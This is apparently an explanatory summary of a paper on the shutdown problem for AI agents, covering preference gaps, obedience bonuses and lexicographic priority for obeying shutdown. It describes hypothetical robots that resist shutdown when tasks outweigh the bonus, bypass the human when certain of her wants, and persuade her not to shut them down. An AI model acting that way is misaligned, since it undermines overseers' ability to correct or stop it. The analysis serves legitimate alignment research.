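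The difference affects whether the robot has a reason to ask her. Suppose it knows her utilities exactly. If she merely can't tell 10 from 11, it does better to pick the 11 itself than to defer. But if her two utility functions disagree, and she chooses rationally and may say that she can't rank the options, deferring is never worse than acting alone. If she instead has to choose every time, she will look error-prone to the robot, and if it is also certain that it knows what she wants, it will always bypass her. A robot that confuses the two kinds of gap may therefore settle a question for her that had no right answer.

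The paper addresses the shutdown problem with strict priority rather than gaps. It starts with a robot that gets a fixed bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down. If the bonus is 100 and each unfinished task is worth 30, the robot obeys with three tasks left but not with four. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which it disobeys. The paper therefore gives obedience strict priority, so the robot considers its tasks only when choosing between equally obedient options. Such preferences are called "lexicographic" because they work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

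A robot like this can have complete preferences, but they violate continuity, because it won't accept even a tiny risk of disobedience for the sake of its tasks. This can make an agent useless if the priority covers something that is always slightly uncertain. The paper's example is a robot with an absolute rule against killing, which might refuse to drive a car at all. The problem is less serious for an instruction to shut down, because that is clearer.

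However, the model assumes the woman's instruction is fixed before the robot acts. If the robot could influence her instruction, it might try to talk her out of shutting it down, even if it gave obedience strict priority. It would be equally obedient whether she told it to shut down and it did, or told it to continue and it did, so it would compare how much work it could finish in each case. The same incentive leads an assistant to ask for easier instructions.
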